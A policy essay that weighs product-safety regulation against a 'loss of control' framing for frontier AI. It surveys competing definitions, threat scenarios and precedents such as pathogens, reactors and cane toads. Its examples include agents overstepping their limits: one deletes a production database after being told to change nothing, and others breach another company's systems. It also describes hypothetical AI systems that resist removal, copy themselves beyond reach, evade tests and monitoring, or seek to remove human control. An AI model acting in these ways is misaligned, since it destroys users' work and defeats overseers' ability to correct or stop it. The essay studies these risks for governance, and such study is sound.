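# Loss of human control or product safety: how advanced AI is framed for regulation

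## What product-safety regulation is and what it assumes

Governments are deciding how to regulate advanced artificial intelligence, and their choice depends on what kind of problem they think it is. One view is that AI is a product, so officials can test, certify and recall it, and people it injures can sue its maker. The other view is that AI's characteristic danger is that people could lose the ability to correct it, and that product rules assume they will keep that ability.

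Comparisons with familiar products are common in the debate. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, complained in October 2026 that washing machines and cartons of milk have to meet more safety rules than AI does, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer that a company should simply not release an unsafe product. The blogger decadeseven develops this remark into an analogy with cars in *A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has called for binding rules like those for cars, airplanes and drugs, as a columnist reports with some suspicion in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). But cars, airplanes and drugs reach the market by very different routes, so it matters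 which comparison is meant. It also matters when in the making of an AI model a rule would apply.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Like any model, it is a mathematical function. Software converts a sentence or an image into numbers, multiplies them by a vast array of other numbers called weights, and turns the result back into words or pictures. No programmer chooses the weights. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan contrasts conventional programs, which record many conscious human decisions, with modern models, which are largely opaque to human understanding.

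Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. In pre-training, they set the model's weights roughly at random and run an algorithm that gives the model the start of a sentence, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The algorithm goes through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers.

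A pretrained model can continue a text and do little else. Post-training makes it useful. People supply sample answers for the model to imitate, and the developer rewards the kind of output that human raters prefer. Since about 2025, developers have also used mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training strengthens the lines of reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Regulators are most interested in pre-release evaluations, which measure a model's abilities and behaviour in order to decide whether the developer may release it.

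Engineers then add other software to the model, such as filters for harmful requests, standing instructions, a web browser or a command line. With enough of this software, the model can work as an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and uses software tools with little supervision.

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a model. Internal deployment is this use inside the company, whether or not the model is later released. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), it usually lasts weeks or months before a possible release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have gone through such a period. Ramakrishnan writes that the main purpose is to improve and automate AI research, though developers also use their models to test and monitor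 other models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. A year later, *Risk Reporting* addressed three regulatory frameworks that require developers to manage the risks of internal use.

Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. The EU legal terms are "placing on the market" and "putting into service". In a closed release, users reach the model through a website or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the weights, monitors for misuse and can cut off access. In an open-weight release, anybody can download, copy and alter the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Some developers give trusted users access first, as Anthropic did in 2026 with a model that it thought too good at hacking for general release. Developers keep collecting feedback and updating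 a model after release, so it is never quite finished in the way that a product like a kettle is.

### From hazard to lawsuit

Product-safety regulation is the body of rules by which governments try to keep dangerous goods off the market and deal with those that reach it. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the usual process in established sectors. The manufacturer first identifies the hazards that could arise from using or misusing the product, then rates the severity and likelihood of each and plots them on a grid, typically three by three or five by five. A brake hose that almost never splits, but kills people when it does, would go in the square for unlikely and significant harm. A policy on acceptable risk then determines which squares the manufacturer may accept.

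The manufacturer has to reduce the other risks in a set order. Where possible, it removes the hazard through design, for example by rounding the edges of a surgical instrument. Failing that, it adds a guard, and then it tells the user about the danger that remains. If any risk is left after these steps, the manufacturer must show that its measures match the state of the art and that the benefits outweigh the risk.

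Legislators seldom write the technical details themselves. In the EU, they set out general "essential requirements" and leave industry-led standards bodies to turn them into steps that a laboratory can verify. Good standards are very specific. For tests that diagnose HIV or SARS-CoV-2, a European Commission specification sets how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should run them, and what scores the test must reach. A company may show that it meets the legal requirements in another way, but if it follows an adopted standard it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means officials assume it has met the corresponding requirement.

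The product is then tested, and either a public official or the manufacturer, depending on the industry, must approve it before it goes on sale. Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer still has to monitor it, revise its risk estimates if they prove too low, report defects, and issue a recall if necessary.

All of these duties apply whether or not anybody has been injured. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Catherine Sharkey explains that a central authority sets and enforces safety requirements before harm occurs, whereas injured people enforce liability afterwards, one lawsuit at a time. Liability is also supposed to prevent harm, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its product and add safety features before launch. DT Next's October 2026 editorial *Product liability* recommends liability for AI, arguing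 that lawsuits have already forced the makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change how they do business.

American plaintiffs can sue over three kinds of defect. An item may differ from its intended design, like a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack; the design itself may be unreasonably dangerous; or the maker may have failed to warn of a risk that was not obvious. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless, applies mainly to the first kind. For designs and warnings, most courts ask something closer to whether the maker acted reasonably. Courts have not settled whether software is a product, though Ramakrishnan notes that a federal trial court in Florida has held that an AI chatbot is one.

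### A brake, a drug and an airliner

American carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve them. For example, eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* sets requirements for the service and parking brakes of light vehicles, including the distance within which the car must stop. To check compliance, NHTSA buys new cars from dealers, so that the sample matches what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them, as its *OVSC Mission* describes. If a car fails, NHTSA investigates, then presses for a recall, and as a last resort holds a public hearing and issues a formal finding against the manufacturer. A manufacturer may even certify a design that the government's test procedure cannot accommodate, a position that NHTSA restated in the Federal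 Register (2020).

The standard itself is strict. It specifies the required performance but not how manufacturers must achieve it. Regulators have proposed adapting it to driverless cars with no pedals, and Automotive Testing Technology International reports that the required stopping distances would not change. The vehicle-safety chapter of the U.S. Code (2023) also prohibits manufacturing, selling or importing vehicles that do not comply.

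A drug company meets its regulator much earlier. It must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving an unapproved drug to people in a clinical trial. It must then wait 30 days, as FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* explains, while reviewers check that the trial would not expose its subjects to unreasonable risk. If they find it unsafe, they impose a "clinical hold" and the trial cannot start. The FDA later reviews evidence from the trials before the drug can be sold. Even then, Sharkey points out, new risks are almost certain to appear once a larger and more varied population takes the drug, and the FDA has limited resources for monitoring some 11,000 drugs on the market. Lawsuits help fill the gap by bringing hazards to light and pushing manufacturers to keep studying their drugs, and the FDA can use what emerges to add requirements.

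An airliner's manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design and a production certificate to manufacture it. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. Early on, officials decide which rules the aircraft must satisfy and write special conditions where needed. The company then proposes how it will show compliance with each regulation. Inspectors examine the prototypes, and flight tests follow. Auditors also review the factory's quality system, because the holder of a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each additional aircraft without proving anything more, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Certifying a new type takes five to nine years.

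The FAA says it has never allowed companies to certify their own aircraft, although it delegates much of the checking to qualified employees of the manufacturers, under its supervision. Even strict review does not guarantee safety. The agency spent about five years reviewing the Boeing 737 MAX, and its experts tested the plane's MCAS flight-control software in the air. Investigators later linked that software to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

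A call to regulate AI like cars, airplanes and drugs therefore covers anything from self-certification to most of a decade of official scrutiny. Product regulation can also begin well before sale. Drug regulators control experiments years before there is anything to sell, and aviation regulators inspect the factory. These regimes all tend to place their strictest checks at the point where people will first be exposed to the danger. For example, a chemist can make a new compound without an investigational application, but a company needs one before giving it to a volunteer.

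### Four assumptions

The three regimes share four assumptions, though they do not lean on them equally.

One assumption is that harm comes mostly after release. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives the example of a faulty brake line, which is of little concern to the public until the car is on a public road. Korzekwa uses the term "product safety model" for AI proposals in which a developer builds a system, has it evaluated, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. He says he is no expert on real product regulation, and his model fits cars better than drugs, because drug regulators expect that people may be harmed during trials. The assumption is strongest in American product liability law, which, Ramakrishnan explains, covers only harm from products that someone has sold or otherwise distributed. Someone harmed by a product that never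 left the developer's premises has to rely on negligence law, which imposes a more general duty to take reasonable care.

Regulators also assume that tests before release predict how a product will behave afterwards. A brake that stops the car in time on the test track should do so on a similar road, and the next thousand brakes off the line should behave like the one tested. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that engineers can usually trust such inferences because they can break an engine, or a conventional program, into simple components, check each one in isolation and then validate the combination. Nobody can do that with a human body, which is one reason drug regulators keep looking for side effects after approving a drug.

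Liability assumes that harm can be repaired or paid for. A court can set damages even for a death, and a manufacturer can insure against them or spread them across its customers through the price. In theory, the manufacturer will take every precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids. This works only if the victim can trace the injury to the product and the defendant has enough money to pay. Where a single failure can kill several hundred people, as with an airliner, governments rely more on approving the product before it is used.

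Finally, somebody must be able to withdraw or fix the product. Recalls, clinical holds and the grounding of aircraft all depend on this, though it is never fully possible. The largest recall on record began in 2015 and involved more than 63 million Takata airbags. Several years later, nearly 16 million of them were still awaiting replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety*. Carmakers could tolerate such an incomplete recall because airbags stay where the factory installed them, and the unreplaced ones fail one at a time.

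### Three framings

Disagreement about how far AI meets these assumptions has produced three framings. In the product-safety framing, governments should treat AI as a product, with rules and liability that apply mainly to what developers release. In the loss-of-control framing, the central danger is that people can no longer reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" what AI systems do (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026), so governments need rules on how developers build and run those systems. In the ordinary-technology framing, named after the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, AI is powerful but normal, and existing institutions can manage its risks. People mix these framings freely. Smith, for example, wanted AI inspected like milk, but in the same interview asked for an "emergency brake" on rogue systems.

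## What "loss of control" means

People define "loss of control" in very different ways. Under the broadest definitions, it had already happened by 2025, when an AI agent bought an item after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Under the narrowest, it happens once and leaves nobody to recover from it. The difference matters in law because California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models both require developers to assess the risk, but according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, neither defines it fully enough to guide consistent oversight.

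### Competing definitions

The EU code describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is much stricter, requiring that general-purpose AI systems be operating outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition had instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this left open whether a case would count if recovery were possible but difficult and costly. Under the 2026 wording, such a case counts if recovery is extremely costly.

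Stix and colleagues discuss a real incident that fits one of the two definitions but not the other. A coding agent wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Its user plainly could not direct it reliably, so a literal reading of the EU code covers the case. The Safety Report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a still broader definition. It lists several alternative conditions, including that a system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, which, read literally, covers a bank's chatbot that writes a customer a poem.

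Other definitions fall in between. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for a system that durably operates beyond effective human control, with irreversible consequences, and excludes one that merely fails.

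*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds a time limit, so that people have lost control if they cannot intervene soon enough to prevent serious harm. Its definition concerns changes that AI makes to a developer's own code and infrastructure, but the time limit also makes sense for AI in general. Loss of control can then be defined as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm.

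All of these definitions are about control over AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong place to start. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which people can lose without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence can no longer do its job, even if every system that produced the evidence obeyed its user. This is a real problem, but the definition is too broad to help regulators identify what is special about frontier models. It also covers an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, and recommendation software that radicalises people on social media.

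People also disagree about whether losing control is itself a harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) cites one view that it is a psychological harm that needs preventing whatever else happens. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm. This view is more useful for regulation because it allows that people could lose control of a system some time before anyone gets hurt.

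### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to settle the meaning by examining how researchers describe the danger. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four prominent definitions. They kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, and placed them on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is both to stop the AI system from doing anything more and to halt whatever it has already set off. Stopping the system may not be enough, because if it had helped to release a virus, the virus would go on spreading after somebody switched the system off.

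They derived three degrees from this. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain, like the deleted database. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. In one such scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Since none was a deviation, the authors conclude that the term should not cover deviations.

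That conclusion is less certain than it looks. People who write scenarios about dangerous AI seldom include minor mishaps, and 28 of the 40 scenarios were dropped because nobody could estimate their cost. And the $1.4 billion line between deviation and bounded loss is borrowed from a US homeland-security threshold for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

A bigger problem is that the authors never measured persistence separately. They used the same dollar estimate for both axes, converting it to a score with the formula

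100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. Each scenario therefore has the same score for severity as for persistence, and all 12 lie on a diagonal line. The paper acknowledges that the two are not always equivalent, but considers them nearly so for these scenarios. That may be right, but the graph cannot show an event that does enormous damage and then stops at once, or one that does little damage and never stops. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) interprets the degrees of loss of control differently. It summarises bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, although the researchers who introduced the category describe it as difficult to contain.

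### Who gives up control, and how much

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people gradually lose control by relying heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions. In Uuk and colleagues' account of passive loss, competition or trust in the systems' judgement leads people to delegate important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for effective oversight to be practical.

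Most of the research concerns active loss. The Safety Report's chapter on loss of control leaves out passive loss, though the report discusses some of it under human autonomy. Uuk and colleagues exclude it from their assessment, and Stix and colleagues set aside human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. These limits are reasonable for a single study, but they make passive loss easy to overlook.

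A classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which Uuk and colleagues adopt, shows why people might give up some control on purpose. It has four kinds of control. Suppose that someone tells an AI agent to free up space on a full disk:

- Under explicit control, the agent follows the order to the letter, and might delete everything.
- Under implicit control, it applies common sense and removes temporary files.
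- Under intention-based control, which Yampolskiy calls "aligned", it works out that the person wants to install a program and makes enough room for that.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order. It manages the disk in whatever way it believes the person would approve of.

Explicit control is dangerous because people's orders are rarely precise enough to follow literally. Complete explicit control is also impossible, because no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders". Each step down the list makes literal-minded accidents less likely but leaves more to the system's judgement. Delegated control, at the bottom, is hard to distinguish from passive loss of control because the system may serve people well, but they no longer direct it.

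Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as an implicit or intention-based failure, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. They treat prediction as a requirement for control, which goes too far. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its owner can still close it. Unpredictable behaviour becomes dangerous when people cannot intervene after it occurs.

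### Malfunction, misuse and misalignment

A malfunction is a fault in a system, whereas loss of control concerns people's ability to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, but distinguishes between the two. Today's systems sometimes produce unwanted output, and people correct it. In the loss-of-control scenarios, much more capable systems undermine the means of correction. Stix and colleagues argue that even a malfunction involving no misaligned goal could lead to loss of control if the faulty system had enough access and authority.

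In a typical case of misuse, the system is under the control of the wrong person. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing scam emails has no trouble directing it. If a thief steals a model, the developer loses control of that copy and the thief gains it, which is why Chin and colleagues insist that control is always relative to somebody. Misuse can also lead to loss of control. The Safety Report notes that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Whoever gave that instruction might then be unable to withdraw it.

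Misalignment means that a system pursues something its developers did not intend. The Safety Report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, but it was only acting in a simulation, and the researchers remained in charge. Uuk and colleagues conclude that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, since safety measures may also contain a misaligned system. The claim that alignment is sufficient needs qualifying, because a developer could control a perfectly aligned system while its users or a government had no say over it, and people could still come to depend on it so much that they stopped checking its work.

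### Four hard cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on borderline cases. In each case below, a general-purpose AI model is assumed to run the software, because most of the definitions cover only such models.

| Case | EU code, read literally | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Stix and colleagues | Definition with a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program loses a fortune in minutes | Yes | No | Deviation if the loss is under $1.4 billion | Yes, briefly |
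| Self-spreading worm | Yes | Yes, if removal is extremely costly | Depends on the damage | Yes, if the harm is serious |
| Agent exceeds its permissions and is shut down | Yes | No | Deviation | No, if people could reliably have stopped it in time |
| Institution cannot take decisions back | Unclear | Yes by its wording, though its chapter covers only active loss | Outside the study | Yes, if serious harm could follow |

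In a hypothetical case, the trading program loses half a billion dollars in ten minutes before an engineer disconnects it. Nobody can reliably direct it during that time, and the engineer stops it too late to prevent serious harm. The Safety Report's definition excludes this case because one person regains control at no cost. Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation. If the program lost $2 billion, their dollar scale would classify the case as bounded loss of control, although disconnecting the program would be no harder. They would also reject the literal reading of the EU code, which classes loss of control as a systemic risk and so requires a significant impact on the EU market.

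A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Its author cannot recall it, and removing it means cleaning every infected machine. An ordinary worm contains no AI and does exactly what its author programmed it to do, so persistence requires neither intelligence nor misalignment. A worm can also persist without doing much damage. One that only displayed a harmless message would still be very hard to remove, but none of the three degrees would fit it.

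Developers of open-weight models cannot modify or shut down copies that other people have downloaded, so the EU code's definition, read literally, would count every open-weight release as a loss of control. The Safety Report avoids this by requiring that a system be outside *anyone's* control, since whoever runs a copy can still switch it off.

Shutting down an agent that exceeds its permissions does not by itself show that people control it. Most of the definitions contain the word "reliably", and one successful shutdown does not prove that the next will work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this point about a 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It found that stopping the agents was no assurance that people could reliably control more capable ones. Whether an operator was in control depends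 on why the shutdown worked. The operator was in control if they noticed at once and had a tested way to stop the agent, but not if they noticed by luck.

Stopping an agent does not always stop the harm. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business AWS was given a routine bug to fix and decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the live system. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026). The length of an outage shows how long repairs take but doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the agent.

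In the last case, people lose control gradually, without an emergency. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 experts, found that people check AI agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give up. A hospital might let AI decide which patients to treat first and, after some years, have no staff who remember how to do it. It could still switch the AI off, but doing so would throw the hospital into chaos. Whether the EU code covers this depends on whether "ability" means having a switch or being able to use it without serious disruption. By the Safety Report's definition, the hospital has lost control if taking the decisions back would be extremely costly. The report cites some evidence that the necessary skills can fade. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had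 fallen by 6% three months after they began working with it.

### Degree or threshold

Chin and colleagues argue that control is a matter of degree and depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A hospital, for example, may have lost control of its triage while the health ministry can still order it to hire and train more staff. On their account, people have been losing control to AI in varying degrees for a long time, and loss of control does not require superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues describe how small degradations in a control system can add up until control is lost.

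The first argument for a threshold is that people can switch a system off, find the fault and do better next time only while they are still able to intervene. After that, the same mistake keeps doing harm for as long as the system runs. Huang and colleagues add that people can fully observe loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to restore control.

These positions are compatible. Let *D* be the time people need to notice a problem and stop the system, and *H* the time the system needs to do serious harm. People are in control while *D* is reliably smaller than *H*. Both can change gradually: *D* grows if the system hides what it is doing or if its overseers lose their skills, and *H* shrinks if the system works faster or gains access to something important. But there is still a point, when *D* overtakes *H*, after which people can no longer prevent the harm by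 reacting to the problem.

The size of the damage does not show whether people can still stop a system. A trading program that loses $1.3 billion and one that loses $1.5 billion fall on opposite sides of the line that Stix and colleagues draw, but engineers would respond to both in the same way. If two agents delete the same files, and the operator shuts down one but the other has already copied itself to servers that nobody can locate, only the first agent's operator can be sure of preventing more damage.

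Persistence here refers to the system, not to how long the harm lasts. The deaths in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were permanent, but regulators could still ground the rest of the fleet, so control was not lost. A system can also be uncontrollable even if it does only trivial harm at first. Severity still affects how urgently a government should act, and the definition includes it in the words "serious harm". Without those words, a harmless computer worm would count as much of an emergency as an AI system that had seized a power grid.

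The threshold is somewhat imprecise, because "reliably" and "extremely costly" are matters of degree. It is also hard to see in advance. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem", since people may be on course for it long before any damage appears. Huang and colleagues respond with a graded score, which is meant to measure how close a model is to conditions under which people could lose control. It multiplies the model's ratings for misaligned motives, for the capability to do harm and for evading monitoring, so the score is zero if any of the three is zero.

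## The argument that frontier AI differs in kind

Supporters of the loss-of-control framing argue that frontier AI breaks the assumptions behind product regulation. In numbered steps, their argument is:

1. Serious harm can occur before a developer releases a model.
2. Tests before release cannot establish that a capable AI agent is safe.
3. Nobody can repair, compensate for or recall the worst harm.
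4. A regime that relies on the opposite of these claims will fail where it matters most.

Therefore frontier AI needs rules on building and running systems, not only on selling them.

Different writers rely on different steps, and they disagree about how drastic the rules should be.

### How the argument developed

The lawyer Matthew Scherer observed in 2016 that the problem of control makes it hard to limit the harm from AI systems once they exist, but does not make it harder to regulate their development beforehand (quoted in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, 2025).

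In February 2023, Korzekwa made an early, explicit case against relying on product regulation. One of his two reasons was that examining or testing an AI system does not yet show how it will behave once deployed. Among his examples is a simulation of evolution in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, Ofria paused the program, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if the rate had increased. Reproduction rates held steady for a while, then began to rise again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there.

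Korzekwa's other reason is that a capable system could do harm during development, for example by copying itself over the internet or manipulating the staff. Product regulation prevents harm by giving influence only to systems that have passed inspection, but he fears that a system could gain influence nobody gave it, before or after release. He still thinks an effective approach may well include product rules, especially early on, and he does not propose an alternative because he is unsure what would work.

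Korzekwa admitted that the proposals he was criticising might be rarer than they seemed to him. But five months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) made one, recommending risk assessment before deployment as a central safeguard, with licensing as a further option.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, consider agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. If such an agent aims to maximise a reward that people might withhold, it has a strong incentive to remove their control. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, so they would forbid developers to build one and strictly control the resources needed to do so. A summary by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), also titled *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), describes a dilemma for testers, who may have to give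 a system a chance to evade human control to find out whether it would.

METR, which evaluates frontier models, made a more moderate version of this argument. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) accepts that testing before release makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, but argues that a developer can endanger outsiders merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Thieves might steal the model, employees might misuse it, or it might pursue goals nobody intended. METR also argues that training a model is less reversible than releasing it through an online service. A developer can stop the risks from the service or from internal use by ending that use, but the weights still exist and somebody could steal them. METR still considers testing before release probably necessary.

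### Leicht's route to a similar conclusion

Anton Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* also calls for rules that apply earlier, but mostly for different reasons. Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worries at least as much that product rules would be too strict as that they would miss the worst dangers.

Leicht's first objection is about trade-offs. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to criminals, and developers cannot easily separate the two uses. A company that has injured one person cannot defend itself in court by pointing to all the others it has helped. Leicht expects that as AI spreads, every affected field will demand restrictions on the harms it notices, while no group will naturally lobby for the benefits. He fears "a technological revolution, supervised by Ernst & Young". The objection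 is somewhat unfair to product regulation, since drug regulators weigh benefits against risks when they approve a drug. But they assess one drug and its uses at a time, and no regulator has a method for weighing better tutoring against more fraud.

Leicht also argues that autonomy breaks the chain of responsibility. If somebody misuses an ordinary tool, the user is to blame, and if it fails in normal use, the developer is. Blame is harder to assign when an agent works for many people at once or has only vague instructions. California's AB 316 partly addresses this problem. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains that under this law, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves in a civil case by arguing that it acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and Leicht's deeper complaint is that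 developers cannot predict in detail what an agent will do. He concludes that strict liability could paralyse deployment without showing developers how to reduce the risk. Strict liability would at least give developers a reason to deploy fewer unpredictable agents, which a more cautious regulator might welcome.

Leicht's third argument concerns cumulative effects. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, no single release caused the damage, and a review of the first iPhone would not have prevented it. The example counts against product rules, but it gives little support to Leicht's alternative of aiming policy at "inputs" such as data, computing power and the companies that build models, because inspecting how Apple developed the phone would not have revealed the problem either.

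Leicht's essay overlaps with the numbered argument mainly where he says product regulation does not cover loss of control over internally deployed models. He thinks this alone is reason to be cautious about using political capital on product rules. To get policy aimed at inputs, he would accept some scams, job losses and crimes that stricter rules might have prevented. His essay therefore supports rules on building AI, but not the general caution that often accompanies them.

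### What "in kind" means

Every new technology differs from earlier ones in some way, so the claim that frontier AI differs in kind needs an exact test. A hazard differs in kind from those a regime was designed for if a failure disables the means of correction the regime depends on. In product regulation, these are mainly recalls, orders to stop selling or operating a product, redesigns and lawsuits.

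Loss of control could cause large and permanent harm, but that alone does not make frontier AI different in kind from other products. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, but manufacturers could still withdraw it, and governments tightened the rules for later drugs.

The test applies to particular failures rather than to a whole technology. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer can update it or take it offline, as with any faulty product. But if an agent has copied itself to servers that nobody can find, neither a recall notice to the developer nor a court order would stop it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the vocabulary of product law when it asserts that a misaligned system with strategic capabilities could not be "recalled", "patched" or "contained" after deployment. The claim that frontier AI differs in kind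 is therefore a claim about some of its possible failures, and it matters only if those failures are realistic.

### Pathogens, reactors and toads

Engineered pathogens come closest to satisfying the whole argument. They can do harm without any release. In 1978, Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox, which a laboratory in her building was studying. They are also hard to test, because researchers cannot infect people to find out how deadly a new strain is, and making the strain creates the danger. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* compares such research to building dangerous AI models to improve safety methods.

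No manufacturer can recall a virus that is spreading. Doctors could still stop the Birmingham outbreak, but they used vaccination and quarantine rather than the tools of product regulation. Even those measures might fail against an engineered virus that spread faster than vaccinators could work. Governments therefore regulate the laboratory. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) draws a similar comparison between AI and early genetic engineering. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on precautions for their own experiments before there was any product to regulate.

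A nuclear reactor shows why rules sometimes have to cover how a system is run. The electricity it produces is no more dangerous than electricity from a coal plant, and testing that electricity would reveal nothing about the reactor. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators pressed the emergency shutdown button during a safety test, and a flaw in the control rods made the power surge. The failure overwhelmed the plant's own means of correction, but the Soviet government could still seal the ruined reactor and modify others of the same design. A reactor does not copy itself, so by the definition above even the Chernobyl failure did not differ in kind.

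Nuclear regulation still offers useful precedents. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. One recommends "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset thresholds. Another examines nuclear liability laws, which often make the operator responsible, cap what it has to pay, and require insurance or a government guarantee. Such laws suggest that ordinary lawsuits deal poorly with the largest accidents. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because both can have irreversible consequences, but notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public.

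An invasive species can spread out of control without having done any harm before its release. In 1935, Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across northern Australia. They had harmed nobody before their release, and a trial in a cage would have revealed little about what they would do in the wild. Once they were breeding there, nobody could recall them. The obvious lesson is to be much stricter about release, not to regulate how people breed toads.

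Some existing hazards already cannot be recalled. Viruses evolve resistance, and toads breed faster than people can catch them. Neither understands the efforts to eradicate it, but a capable AI system might understand how its developers meant to correct it and plan around them. This would make AI harder to control than a virus in one respect, which adds to the argument, though the argument does not depend on it.

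### An existing class of hazardous activities

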